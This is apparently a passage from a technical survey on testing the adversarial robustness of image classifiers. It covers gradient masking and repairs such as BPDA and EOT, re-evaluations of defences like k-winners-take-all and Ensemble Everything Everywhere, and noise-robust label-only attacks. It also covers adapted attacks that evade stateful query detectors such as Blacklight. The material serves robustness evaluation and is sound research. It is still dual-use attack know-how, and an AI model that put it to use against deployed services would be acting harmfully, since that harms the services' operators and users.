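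RobustBench also publishes a "best known" robust accuracy wherever another attack has beaten AutoAttack. This correction matters most for methods that add a component to a trained network. MeanSparse, for example, adds an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's features. Added to Bartoldson's network, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. APGD with a substitute gradient for the added operation lowered that to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy. The same happened with two other base networks, one on each dataset.

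A defence by Kang and colleagues (2021) that adds a differential-equation layer lost even more accuracy, falling from 71.28% to 64.20%, when an evaluator attacked it with adversarial examples made on its base network. In each of these cases, the added component made AutoAttack less effective without making the network more robust.

None of the top figures includes a label-only attack, and each covers a single norm and budget. RobustBench began with separate lists for $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ because researchers had studied those two norms most, and a model's place on one list is a poor guide to its place on the other. A network that is robust at $8/255$ in $L_\infty$ is guaranteed to be robust in $L_2$ only up to 0.031. Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 models in $L_2$ at 0.5, which lets an attacker change a single colour value by 127 levels, about 16 times as much as the $L_\infty$ budget allows.

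## Testing with loss-surface attacks when the gradient misleads

An evaluator who runs PGD on a network has to test the attack as well as the network. This means running PGD carefully, measuring how the run went and, if the gradient is misleading, choosing a fix that suits the cause.

### Running the attack and watching it

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-ran the attacks on several published defences and recorded what had gone wrong in each. Their work and the two case studies below suggest the following routine:

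1. Run until the loss stops rising. Record the highest loss so far at each step. If the last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total rise, keep going. An ensemble defence had 48% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD and 0% under 100.
2. Keep the best point of the run. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used attack libraries returned the last point, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.
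3. Start again from several random points. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that repetition can often lower the measured accuracy by 10% or more.
4. Try more than one loss.
5. Check that the average loss climbs. If it jumps up and down while the attack finds an occasional adversarial example, the gradient isn't guiding the search.
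6. Plot the loss around a few images, at more than one scale.

Keeping the best point an attack finds, rather than the last one, matters most on a jagged loss surface. The original attack on a k-winners-take-all network left it with 67% accuracy, but on 23% of the images the attack had found an adversarial example and then moved away from it. Keeping those points would have lowered the accuracy to about 44% with no other change to the attack.

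The choice of loss can matter even more. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with cross-entropy and with the DLR loss on 100 test images per defence, then ran an attack they had repaired for that defence. The last two defences in the table reject suspicious inputs, so an attack on them must also avoid rejection.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
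| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

The DLR loss exposes the weakness of distillation, as its design would suggest, but does worse than cross-entropy on both detectors. It does worse on Deep Neural Rejection because it divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. That network gives nearly equal scores to inputs unlike its training data, so the gap almost vanishes and the loss saturates.

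An evaluator can plot the loss while moving away from an image along the gradient. Gomes found three typical shapes for this curve. On an undefended network the loss rises quickly and stays high, and on a robust one it rises much less. On a network with masked gradients it rises sharply close to the image and then falls again, so a large step in that direction doesn't help the attack.

A coarse plot can miss small-scale irregularities in the loss, so Pintor and colleagues also sample 100 points within an $L_2$ distance of 0.001 of the image and compute the average relative change in the loss. They treat a change of 10% or more as a sign that the gradient is unreliable.

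### Planting an adversarial example

All of these checks look for known symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack more directly by giving it a network in which they know an adversarial example exists. They compare this to a unit test in software, which runs one component on a problem with a known answer. For each test image $x$, the procedure is:

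1. Draw 999 random points inside the ball around $x$, and one point at a corner of the $L_\infty$ ball, where every colour value has changed by exactly $\varepsilon$.
2. Run all of them, and $x$ itself, through the defended network up to its last layer, and save the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for $x$ and the inner points and one for the corner point. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
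4. Move the border between the classes almost up to the corner point, so that few other points in the ball fall on its side.
5. Run the original attack, unchanged, on the modified network.

The corner point is an adversarial example for the new network, so an attack that finds nothing has failed. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try random sampling with roughly as many queries as the attack uses. If random points succeed often, the test is too easy to measure the attack's strength.

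They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. One of them, by Sarkar and colleagues, had reported 60.15% robust accuracy, but its attack found only 4% of the planted examples. The evaluation code let the network's normalisation statistics change while the attack ran. With the statistics frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted example and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

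The test can also rank attacks. A defence by Mustafa and colleagues had 32.32% accuracy under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under the boundary attack FAB. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, FAB still found every planted example, while PGD and APGD found fewer.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. One faulty evaluation passed because its mistake was not in the attack itself. It had tried to move the model away from its predicted label instead of the true one, so on misclassified images it sometimes changed the prediction to the correct label. The modified network classifies every clean image correctly, so this mistake did not affect the test. Another faulty evaluation passed because random sampling already succeeded on more than 75% of images. Improved attacks on four of the defences greatly lowered accuracy but still failed the test, which suggests that even better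 attacks exist.

### Repairing the gradient

When an attack fails these checks, the next step is to find out what spoils the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They got past six of those completely and one partially.

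A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong because part of the defence isn't differentiable or is numerically unstable. Suppose a defence rounds both inputs of the small classifier $s(x)=3x_1+4x_2-2$ to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to $(1,1)$ doesn't change the rounded values, so the gradient there is zero and PGD can't move the input.

The repair is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the full defence forwards, rounding included, but replaces the rounding with a differentiable substitute when it computes the gradient. If $g$ is a filter that changes its input only slightly, the simplest substitute is to act as if it did nothing:

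$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\ \approx\ \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

In the example, this restores the gradient $(3,4)$. With an $L_2$ budget of 1.1, PGD then reaches $(0.34,\,0.12)$, which the defence rounds to $(0.3,\,0.1)$. The score there is $-0.7$, so the attack fools the complete defence.

Thermometer encoding is a defence of this type. It converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Its designers built their own attack for these discrete inputs, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth substitute for the encoding's steps and reduced accuracy to 0%. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% they measured for Mądry's adversarial training without the encoding. The designers had trained this version on examples from their own weak attack, which gave it little protection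 against a stronger one.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that use fresh random numbers for every query. Each query gives a different gradient, and one sample may say little about the average. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages $n$ of them at every step:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_r[f_r(x)]\ \approx\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

Averaging $n$ gradient samples divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. If the true gradient is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 to each coordinate, a single sample points in an almost random direction. Averaging 100 samples lowers the standard deviation to 5, which is still as large as the gradient, and averaging 10,000 lowers it to 0.5.

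The designers of a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image called an attack over a large number of random patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one using EOT, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. They counted an image as broken only if the model got it wrong all ten times. Testing a random defence requires some rule like this, because the defence may misclassify an image on one query and not on the next.

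Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a filter that repeatedly adjusts an image before it is classified. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the filter by choosing a function $h$ whose outputs the filter leaves unchanged, setting $x=h(z)$, and searching over $z$. BPDA can also work. Athalye and colleagues used it on PixelDefend, which replaces an image with a more probable one nearby, and reduced its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

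A tester can also attack a copy of the model that lacks the troublesome component, then try the resulting images on the full defence. Unlike BPDA, this never runs the component during the search, so it works only if the copy behaves much like the original. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG, on top of a network with an added layer that distorts its outputs. Attacks transferred from the undefended network left accuracy at 51% to 74%, whereas BPDA through both components left it at about 1%. They also warn that when AutoAttack fails on the copy, it returns the original image and discards a changed image that might have fooled the full defence.

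### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, deliberately shattered the gradient with an activation function called k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a version in which $k$ was a tenth of the layer's size.

In a layer with four values and $k=2$, the values $(5.0,\,3.1,\,3.0,\,0.2)$ become $(5.0,\,3.1,\,0,\,0)$. If a slight change to the image raises the third value to 3.2, the output becomes $(5.0,\,0,\,3.2,\,0)$, and the next layer receives a very different input. Backpropagation at the original image runs only through the first two values, so the gradient does not reflect this jump.

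With many such layers, the jumps lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit along a random direction, and found repeated jumps within a 0.1% change to the input. Between jumps, the loss was roughly constant. The gradient therefore describes the loss only on the current small plateau.

Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% accuracy for a plain k-WTA network on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$, and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. They ran attacks for 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and also tried transfer attacks from an independently trained network. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't usually disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. Even when PGD ran for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples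 by chance.

Their final attack averages over the plateaus. At each step it draws $M=20{,}000$ noisy copies of the image, with a standard deviation of $\sigma=8/255$, and computes

$$g(x)=\frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j)+\nabla_x L(x-\delta_j)\Big].$$

After 100 steps of this attack, the plain network had 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 0.16%. Mądry's network keeps about 44% without the activation, so the activation had made adversarial training worse. The attack takes two million gradient computations per image, more passes than a fully converged Boundary Attack.

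The printed formula averages gradients, although the text leading up to it proposes estimating them from finite differences, which use the loss values themselves:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\Big]\delta_j.$$

Averaged gradients and finite differences converge to the same direction on a smooth loss, but may not on a loss with jumps. For example, if a loss is flat except for a jump of 0.1 every 0.1 units, every sampled gradient is zero, so the average of 20,000 gradients is zero, while finite differences recover the overall slope of 1. Averaging the sampled losses before backpropagating doesn't help, because it gives exactly the average of the sampled gradients.

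Averaging gradients can work on k-WTA if the plateaus are slightly tilted and their tilts share a direction. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes the attack as PGD with an averaging technique that better estimates the gradient. Pintor and colleagues' results support this reading, since their repaired attack averages the PGD loss over 2,000 noisy points and reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%. Their convergence check still flagged 6% of the images after the repair, so the true accuracy under attack may be below 9%. Anyone reusing Tramèr and colleagues' attack should check the released code, because only one of the two versions works on a defence with completely flat plateaus.

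### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence whose gradients seemed healthy. It stacks copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and runs the stack through one network. Linear classifiers attached to many of the network's layers each produce logits, which a rule called CrossMax combines.

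CrossMax first shifts each layer's logits so that its top class has 0. It then shifts each class's values so that the highest across the layers is 0, and returns the $k$-th highest value for each class. With three layers and $k=2$, it works like this:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 3 (fooled) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
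| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The mean picks "dog" because one layer is very confident, whereas CrossMax picks "cat". But CrossMax discards most of the gradient. The dog score depends only on layer 2 here, so small changes in the other layers don't affect it. The cat score stays at 0 as long as two layers rank "cat" first, so its gradient is zero.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued for their defence by noting that changes steering the model towards a class produced pictures people could recognise as that class. They presented this as a side effect of robustness. Many robust models do have this property, and it suggests that an attack can follow the gradient, at least over large distances.

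In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024, revised 2025), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues tested the defence with the released training code. A plot of the loss showed tall spikes. Fixing the random numbers made the surface much smoother but left a local minimum. Averaging over many random draws also smoothed it, leaving only small spikes. When they ran the original evaluation code on a network with planted adversarial examples, the code found only 60% of them.

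They then built a stronger attack in stages, with an $L_\infty$ perturbation budget of $8/255$. Each figure is the percentage of 100 test images classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + averaging over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
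| + more steps, more samples and a logit-gap loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| APGD with transfer and averaging | 16.4 | 16.8 |
| + larger starting budget | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| + 1,000 steps | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Best of both attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Even plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to PGD's many steps. The copy without CrossMax uses the mean of the layers' logits instead. Adversarial examples made on this copy cut the full defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, more than any other stage. Averaging over random samples seems to add little in the table, but the last PGD stage also raised the number of samples, to as many as 100 per step. In a separate test with APGD, Zhang and colleagues found that using many samples was crucial, but that using more than 100 brought no consistent gain.

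With the larger starting budget, APGD searches within $3\varepsilon$, then $2\varepsilon$, and finally $\varepsilon$ for the last 40% of the steps, so the returned image stays within the permitted budget.

With only 100 images, an accuracy of 11% has a sampling error of about 3 points, so the ranking of the last few attacks is uncertain. The drop from 61.8% is far too large to be sampling error.

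The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to an attack that ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited the change to $8/255$ from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. When Fort reran the code, the total change was about $15.8/255$ after two rounds and $23.6/255$ after three, and it could reach $160/255$ after twenty. Zhang's team confirmed and corrected the error.

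They now save the finished adversarial examples to disk and check them with a separate script that uses only the original images and defence. This is a good rule for any attack with several stages, because it catches a wrong budget whatever the cause.

Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defence under correctly bounded attacks. The 13.6% is for the smaller released version, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Fort helped design the defence and gives few details of the attacks, and stronger attacks could lower that accuracy.

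He also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture he showed two attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose the same labels as the model. If a change of $8/255$ really turns a small picture of a house into a picture of a road, the model has made no mistake. But two pictures are too few to tell how often this happens, and only some of the changes in the examples Zhang and colleagues examined looked like the new class. They mention an earlier defence, ME-Net, whose gradients were also easy to interpret but which had low robustness under adaptive attacks.

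### When a mixed package misses the masking

Although AutoAttack combines several different attacks, it overstated the robust accuracy of Ensemble Everything Everywhere by 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) uses a much simpler defence to show how every attack in such a combination can fail.

In one experiment, researchers put a denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. A direct connection carried the image around the denoiser, so its output stayed close to its input. They trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch and at a tiny learning rate. The gradient became almost useless, even though every component was differentiable and they found no numerical errors.

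They also built randomised ensembles, which pick one of three models at random for each query. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images for ResNet-18 classifiers. BPDA treats the denoiser as if it did nothing.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91 | 0 | 1 | – |
| One classifier with denoiser | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice of three | 92 | 2 | 76 | – |
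| Random choice of three, with denoisers | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The denoiser stops PGD but not Square Attack, which needs no gradient. Choosing a random model to answer each query stops Square Attack but not PGD. Square Attack is guided by a score gap, which may now narrow only because a different model answered. A defence with both components therefore withstands both attacks, although nearly every image still has an adversarial example within the budget. APGD with averaging, followed by Square Attack, reduced the combined defence's accuracy to 70%.

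Boytsov and colleagues put a denoiser in front of one adversarially trained classifier, and accuracy was still 92.4% after AutoAttack's APGD attacks. FAB, AutoAttack's boundary search, also needs the gradient and didn't break any more images. Square Attack then lowered accuracy to 41.0%. When the defence chose at random among three such models, accuracy was still 90.8% after the whole sequence of attacks.

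Adversarial examples generated against the classifiers without their denoisers reduced that 90.8% to 18.2%. This attack was no more sophisticated than the others, but it required knowing that the denoiser was there and could be left out. AutoAttack doesn't check for removable components. When it detects randomness, it prints a warning and suggests a version that contains only gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss. An evaluator should therefore remove each added component in turn, attack what is left, and test the resulting images on the complete defence.

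## Testing with decision-boundary attacks when answers are noisy or queries are logged

A label-only attack such as HopSkipJump never uses the model's gradient, so a defence can't stop it by spoiling the gradient. The attack can still miss adversarial examples within the perturbation budget if the evaluator stops it too early, the defence gives random answers, or the service refuses to answer. Some defences rely on random answers or refusals, and a failed attack on one of them is little evidence of robustness until the evaluator has ruled out these causes.

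### Running the attack and reporting it

The distances that HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack return keep shrinking until the search converges. A sound test therefore goes like this:

1. Attack the bare network first, with the defence switched off. An ordinary network has adversarial examples very close to almost every image. If the attack can't find them there, its failure on the defended network means nothing.
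2. Choose starting points. An untargeted attack can start from noise that the model misclassifies or from a photograph of another class. Use several for each image and keep the closest result, because the search can settle at a point on the boundary that isn't the nearest one.
3. Set a query budget and count every query towards it, including those spent finding a starting point.
4. Record the smallest distance after each round, and plot the median against the number of queries for both networks. If a curve is still falling at the end, run the attack for longer.
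5. Turn the distances into robust accuracy. For any perturbation budget, this is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the smallest distance found is above the budget.
6. Submit the finished images to the complete defence again. If its answers are random, submit each image many times and report how often the model misclassifies it.

Measuring an attack's distance at only one query count can make an undefended network look robust. HopSkipJump's median $L_2$ distance on an undefended CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.56 after 1,000 queries to 0.13 after 20,000. With a perturbation budget of 0.5, an evaluator who stopped at 1,000 queries would have counted at least half the attacked images as robust. Running 20,000 queries on each of 500 images takes ten million forward passes, so most evaluators will have to limit themselves to a few hundred images.

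Comparing the two curves also helps to show what a defence does. If the defended network's curve falls more slowly but ends at the same distance, the defence has only increased the number of queries the search needs. If it levels off at a greater distance, either the boundary has moved or the search has got stuck, and telling which requires a different attack.

### Why random answers break the search

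Randomised defences slightly change the input or the network for every query, for example by adding noise, cropping the image at random or switching off random units (dropout). *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) explains why even a little randomness makes the HopSkipJump attack fail.

The binary search is the most fragile part. For example, suppose the classifier is $s(x)=3x_1+4x_2-2$ and the search runs along the line from $(0,0)$, which is labelled B, to the original at $(1,1)$. The first query is at $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which is labelled A. If the answer is wrongly B, the search looks for the boundary between $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and the original. There is no boundary there, so every later answer is A and the search converges to $(0.5,\,0.5)$. It reports an adversarial example at distance 0.71, closer than the true boundary distance of 1, although the classifier labels that point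 correctly.

A binary search never returns to the half it has discarded, so one early wrong answer is enough to make it miss the boundary. Under HopSkipJump's stopping rule, a search on a 784-pixel MNIST image takes about 15 halvings. If 5% of the answers are wrong, 54% of searches contain at least one error, and if 10% are wrong, 79% do. Asking three times at each step and taking the majority answer lowers these figures to 10% and 35%, but triples the number of queries.

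These errors carry over into the estimate of the boundary's normal, because HopSkipJump probes a tiny neighbourhood of the point that the binary search returned. If that point is not on the boundary, all the probes get the same label apart from random errors, and averaging them gives a random direction.

Noise also weakens the estimate at the boundary itself. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measure its quality by the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true normals, where 1 is perfect. The expected cosine is approximately

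$$C\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{d-1}{n\,\alpha^2}}},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $n$ is the number of probes and $\alpha$ is the average signal from one probe. Without noise, $\alpha$ is about 0.80. On a CIFAR-10 image, HopSkipJump's first 100 probes then give a cosine of only 0.14, which is enough for the attack to make progress. If 10% of the answers are wrong, $\alpha$ falls by a fifth, and the same cosine takes 156 probes.

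That is a modest drawback, but noise inside the model is much worse because the label no longer switches sharply at the boundary. With noise of 0.05 on both inputs, the small classifier's score has a standard deviation of 0.25. A probe 0.001 past the boundary changes the score by 0.005, so the model returns the new label 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% at the boundary. A probe 0.05 past it gets the new label 84% of the time.

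For short probes, $\alpha$ is proportional to probe length, so halving the length quadruples the number of probes needed. If a typical probe crosses 1% of the zone in which the label is uncertain, $\alpha$ is about 0.02, and HopSkipJump needs roughly 160,000 probes instead of 100.

### PopSkipJump

PopSkipJump is a version of HopSkipJump that measures the noise and adjusts the number of queries to it. Its search runs along the line from the misclassified point, at $t=0$, to the original, at $t=1$. It assumes that the probability of getting the true label follows an S-shaped curve,

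$$p(t)=\nu+(1-2\nu)\,\sigma\big(a(t-z)\big),$$

where $z$ is the position of the boundary, $a$ is the steepness of the curve and $\nu$ is the share of answers that are wrong however far the point is from the boundary. The attack keeps a probability distribution over these three numbers. It queries the point whose answer should reveal most about them, updates the distribution and repeats. It stops when ten more queries would save no more than about ten probes in the next step.

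The attack uses the fitted curve to calculate how many probes it needs to match the cosine that HopSkipJump would reach without noise. It also uses much longer probes, about 1,700 times as long on CIFAR-10. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues chose this length after finding that it did not noticeably worsen the attack on networks without noise.

They compared the attacks on an MNIST network that replaced a share of its answers with a different digit chosen at random. The table gives the median distance found, as an $L_2$ length divided by $\sqrt d$, with the number of queries relative to PopSkipJump in brackets.

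| Labels flipped | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 (0.90) | 0.005 (2.70) | 0.006 (1) |
| 5% | 0.022 (0.74) | 0.007 (2.35) | 0.006 (1) |
| 10% | 0.036 (0.73) | 0.013 (2.27) | 0.006 (1) |

With 10% of labels flipped, an evaluator who used HopSkipJump would have overestimated the distance to the boundary at least sixfold. PopSkipJump needs few extra queries here, using 1.11 times as many as HopSkipJump without noise and 1.37 times as many with 10% noise. Voting uses more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still ends up twice as far away with 10% noise.

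False successes don't distort these distances because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the network's actual class probabilities to move each result along its line to the point where the true and wrong classes are equally likely. Without this correction, a noisy search that stopped too early would have looked better than one that found the boundary. An evaluator who can only query the model can approximate this correction by resubmitting each finished image many times.

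They then attacked networks defended with dropout, Gaussian noise and random cropping, using 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's median distance was almost the same at every noise level and about equal to HopSkipJump's on the undefended network. They conclude that these defences add almost no robustness against label-only attacks.

The defences raised the number of queries an attack needed. At high noise levels, an attack could need a million queries per image, which took about a minute on one graphics card for MNIST and a few minutes for CIFAR-10. That many queries is a serious obstacle for someone attacking a service from outside, but not for someone who has the model.

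The result for Gaussian noise concerns single noisy answers, so it doesn't contradict the certificates of randomised smoothing, which apply to the majority vote over many such answers. PopSkipJump searches for the boundary where that majority changes, and a valid certificate means no such boundary lies within the certified radius. An image exactly on the boundary fools the defence only about half the time.

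Voting becomes more practical with longer probes. When the network drew its label at random from its class probabilities, voting with HopSkipJump's own probe length needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to get equally close to the original image. Using PopSkipJump's probe length narrowed the gap dramatically, though PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries. An evaluator who can switch the randomness off can use fewer queries by running HopSkipJump on the bare network and then trying the finished images on the full defence.

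### Defences that distort the scores and keep the label

Square Attack and similar searches keep a change if it narrows the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. A service can misdirect them by reporting a false gap without changing the top class, so clean accuracy stays the same.

A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) misleads attackers by reversing changes in the gap. Its linear version reports a true gap $m$ between 0 and 6 as $6-m$, so when an attacker narrows the gap from 5 to 4, the reported gap widens from 1 to 2. An attacker who suspects this can look for wider gaps instead. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) therefore proposes a defence that misleads a search in both directions.

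Dashed Line Defense divides the range of possible gaps into intervals of length 6, and each interval into narrow strips. If $r$ is how far the true gap lies above the bottom of its interval, the defence reports that bottom value plus $1.8+0.7r$ in half of the strips and plus $1.8-0.3r$ in the others. True gaps of 5.0, 4.9 and 4.75 are reported as 0.30, 5.23 and 0.38. Every true gap between 0 and 5 is reported as more than 0.30, so a search at 5.0 that accepts only smaller reported gaps stays there unless a single step takes the true gap below zero, where the input is already misclassified.

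Fu and colleagues tested this with versions of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. The table shows the percentage of images that one of their three networks still classified correctly. The reversing attack switches between seeking smaller and larger gaps whenever it stalls. The annealing attack sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less often as the search goes on.

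| Defence | Ordinary attack | Reversing attack | Annealing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 5.9 | 58.1 |
| AAA, linear | 73.4 | 22.2 | 61.9 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3 | 71.9 | 60.9 |

Reversing breaks AAA but not Dashed Line Defense, which is good evidence that the new design fixes that weakness. In the first row, annealing leaves an undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, although the ordinary attack brings it down to 1.6%, so annealing is too weak to show how robust the defended network is. Fu and colleagues take the 60.9% under annealing as the defence's worst case and call it an equilibrium between the best attack and the best defence, but the true worst case could be far lower. Annealing is also weak against the other two networks, leaving them with 61.5% and 78.0% accuracy without any defence.

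They also prove that an ordinary search has almost no chance of success, even with unlimited queries, if the gap is at least 6 at the start and no single step changes it much. For example, if each step changes the gap by at most 0.5, the chance of success against a randomised version of the defence is at most $1/2^{11}$, or about 0.05%. In the experiment, the ordinary attack succeeded against that version on about 30% of the images, so one of the proof's assumptions must fail for many images.

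Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, choose the false scores by optimisation. Their defence calculates which change to the image would really narrow the gap $f$. It then looks for reported probabilities whose own gap $\tilde f$ would send an attacker in as different a direction as possible:

$$\min\ \langle\nabla_x f(x),\,\nabla_x\tilde f(x)\rangle .$$

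The optimisation can change the probabilities by at most 0.5 in total, and the top class always stays the same. With 1,000 queries per image, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 99.38% to 30.71% for $L_\infty$ attacks and from 87.76% to 4.15% for $L_2$ attacks.

In the $L_\infty$ test, the successful attacks took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended network. So nearly all the successes came at the start, and the search then got stuck. Restarting the attack several times within the 1,000 queries would be an obvious check.

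Javeri and colleagues test two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet network and report a success rate of 30.12% for the better one. Ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.83% of images on the same network in $L_\infty$. If the adaptive attacks used the same norm, they were weaker than the attack they were meant to improve on. One of them averages ten answers to each query, which wastes nine of them because this defence always gives the same answer to the same query.

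Neither of these 2026 defences changes the label, so neither has any effect on a label-only attack. Fu and colleagues write that the defence "neither helps nor harms" in this setting. Javeri and colleagues limit their claims to score-based attacks, which they consider stronger and harder to defend against.

However, HopSkipJump's median distance after 1,000 queries was 0.56, well within the $L_2$ budget of 1.0 that Javeri and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. If their network is about as vulnerable as the one in the earlier HopSkipJump test, HopSkipJump would succeed on more than half the images with the same number of queries, while Square Attack succeeded on 4.15%.

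A service that returns only labels reveals less than one that returns distorted scores, and requires no extra computation. Distorting the scores makes sense only if users need them, but it also makes the scores less accurate for those users. Javeri and colleagues report an average total change of 0.58 on ImageNet, which is above the limit set in the optimisation, perhaps because the method adjusts the probabilities again afterwards. A change of that size could turn a reported confidence of 90% into 61%. The defence also makes each prediction take about 15% longer.

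### Refusing queries that look alike

Search attacks send many slightly different versions of the same image. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting attackers by looking for these near-duplicates. Their system stores each user's recent queries in a compressed form, produced by a network trained to give similar pictures similar codes. It calculates each new query's average distance from the most similar earlier ones. If that distance is too small, it flags the query and cancels the account, so the difficulty of an attack depends on how many accounts it needs.

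The designers set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would get 1,000 false alarms daily, and the designers accept that a real service may need a lower rate. The test is also easy because the photographs are unrelated, whereas an innocent user who uploads frames from a video sends similar images and could set off more false alarms.

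Blacklight, a later system, compares each query with those of all users, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker. It rounds the pixel values, computes short fingerprints (hashes) of many segments of the image, and rejects a query that shares too many fingerprints with an earlier one. PIHA works similarly with a different kind of fingerprint, and IIoT-SDA applies the idea to malware.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight, PIHA, IIoT-SDA and the original 2019 system with six attacks they had adapted to avoid detection. An attacker can learn something from each rejection about what the system counts as similar, and the adapted attacks use this information. The table gives percentage success rates over 100 inputs, with at most 100,000 queries per input. Without adaptation,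 HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack both scored 0% in every row.

| Detector | Data | HopSkipJump, adapted | Boundary Attack, adapted | Best of the six, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 82 | 98 | 99 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 50 | 38 | 100 |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 76 | 90 | 99 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 91 | 46 | 100 |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | 100 | 30 | 100 |

Feng and colleagues estimate that the queries for a successful attack would cost between $1 and $18 on a commercial service. Their attacks on the 2019 system succeeded almost 100% of the time.

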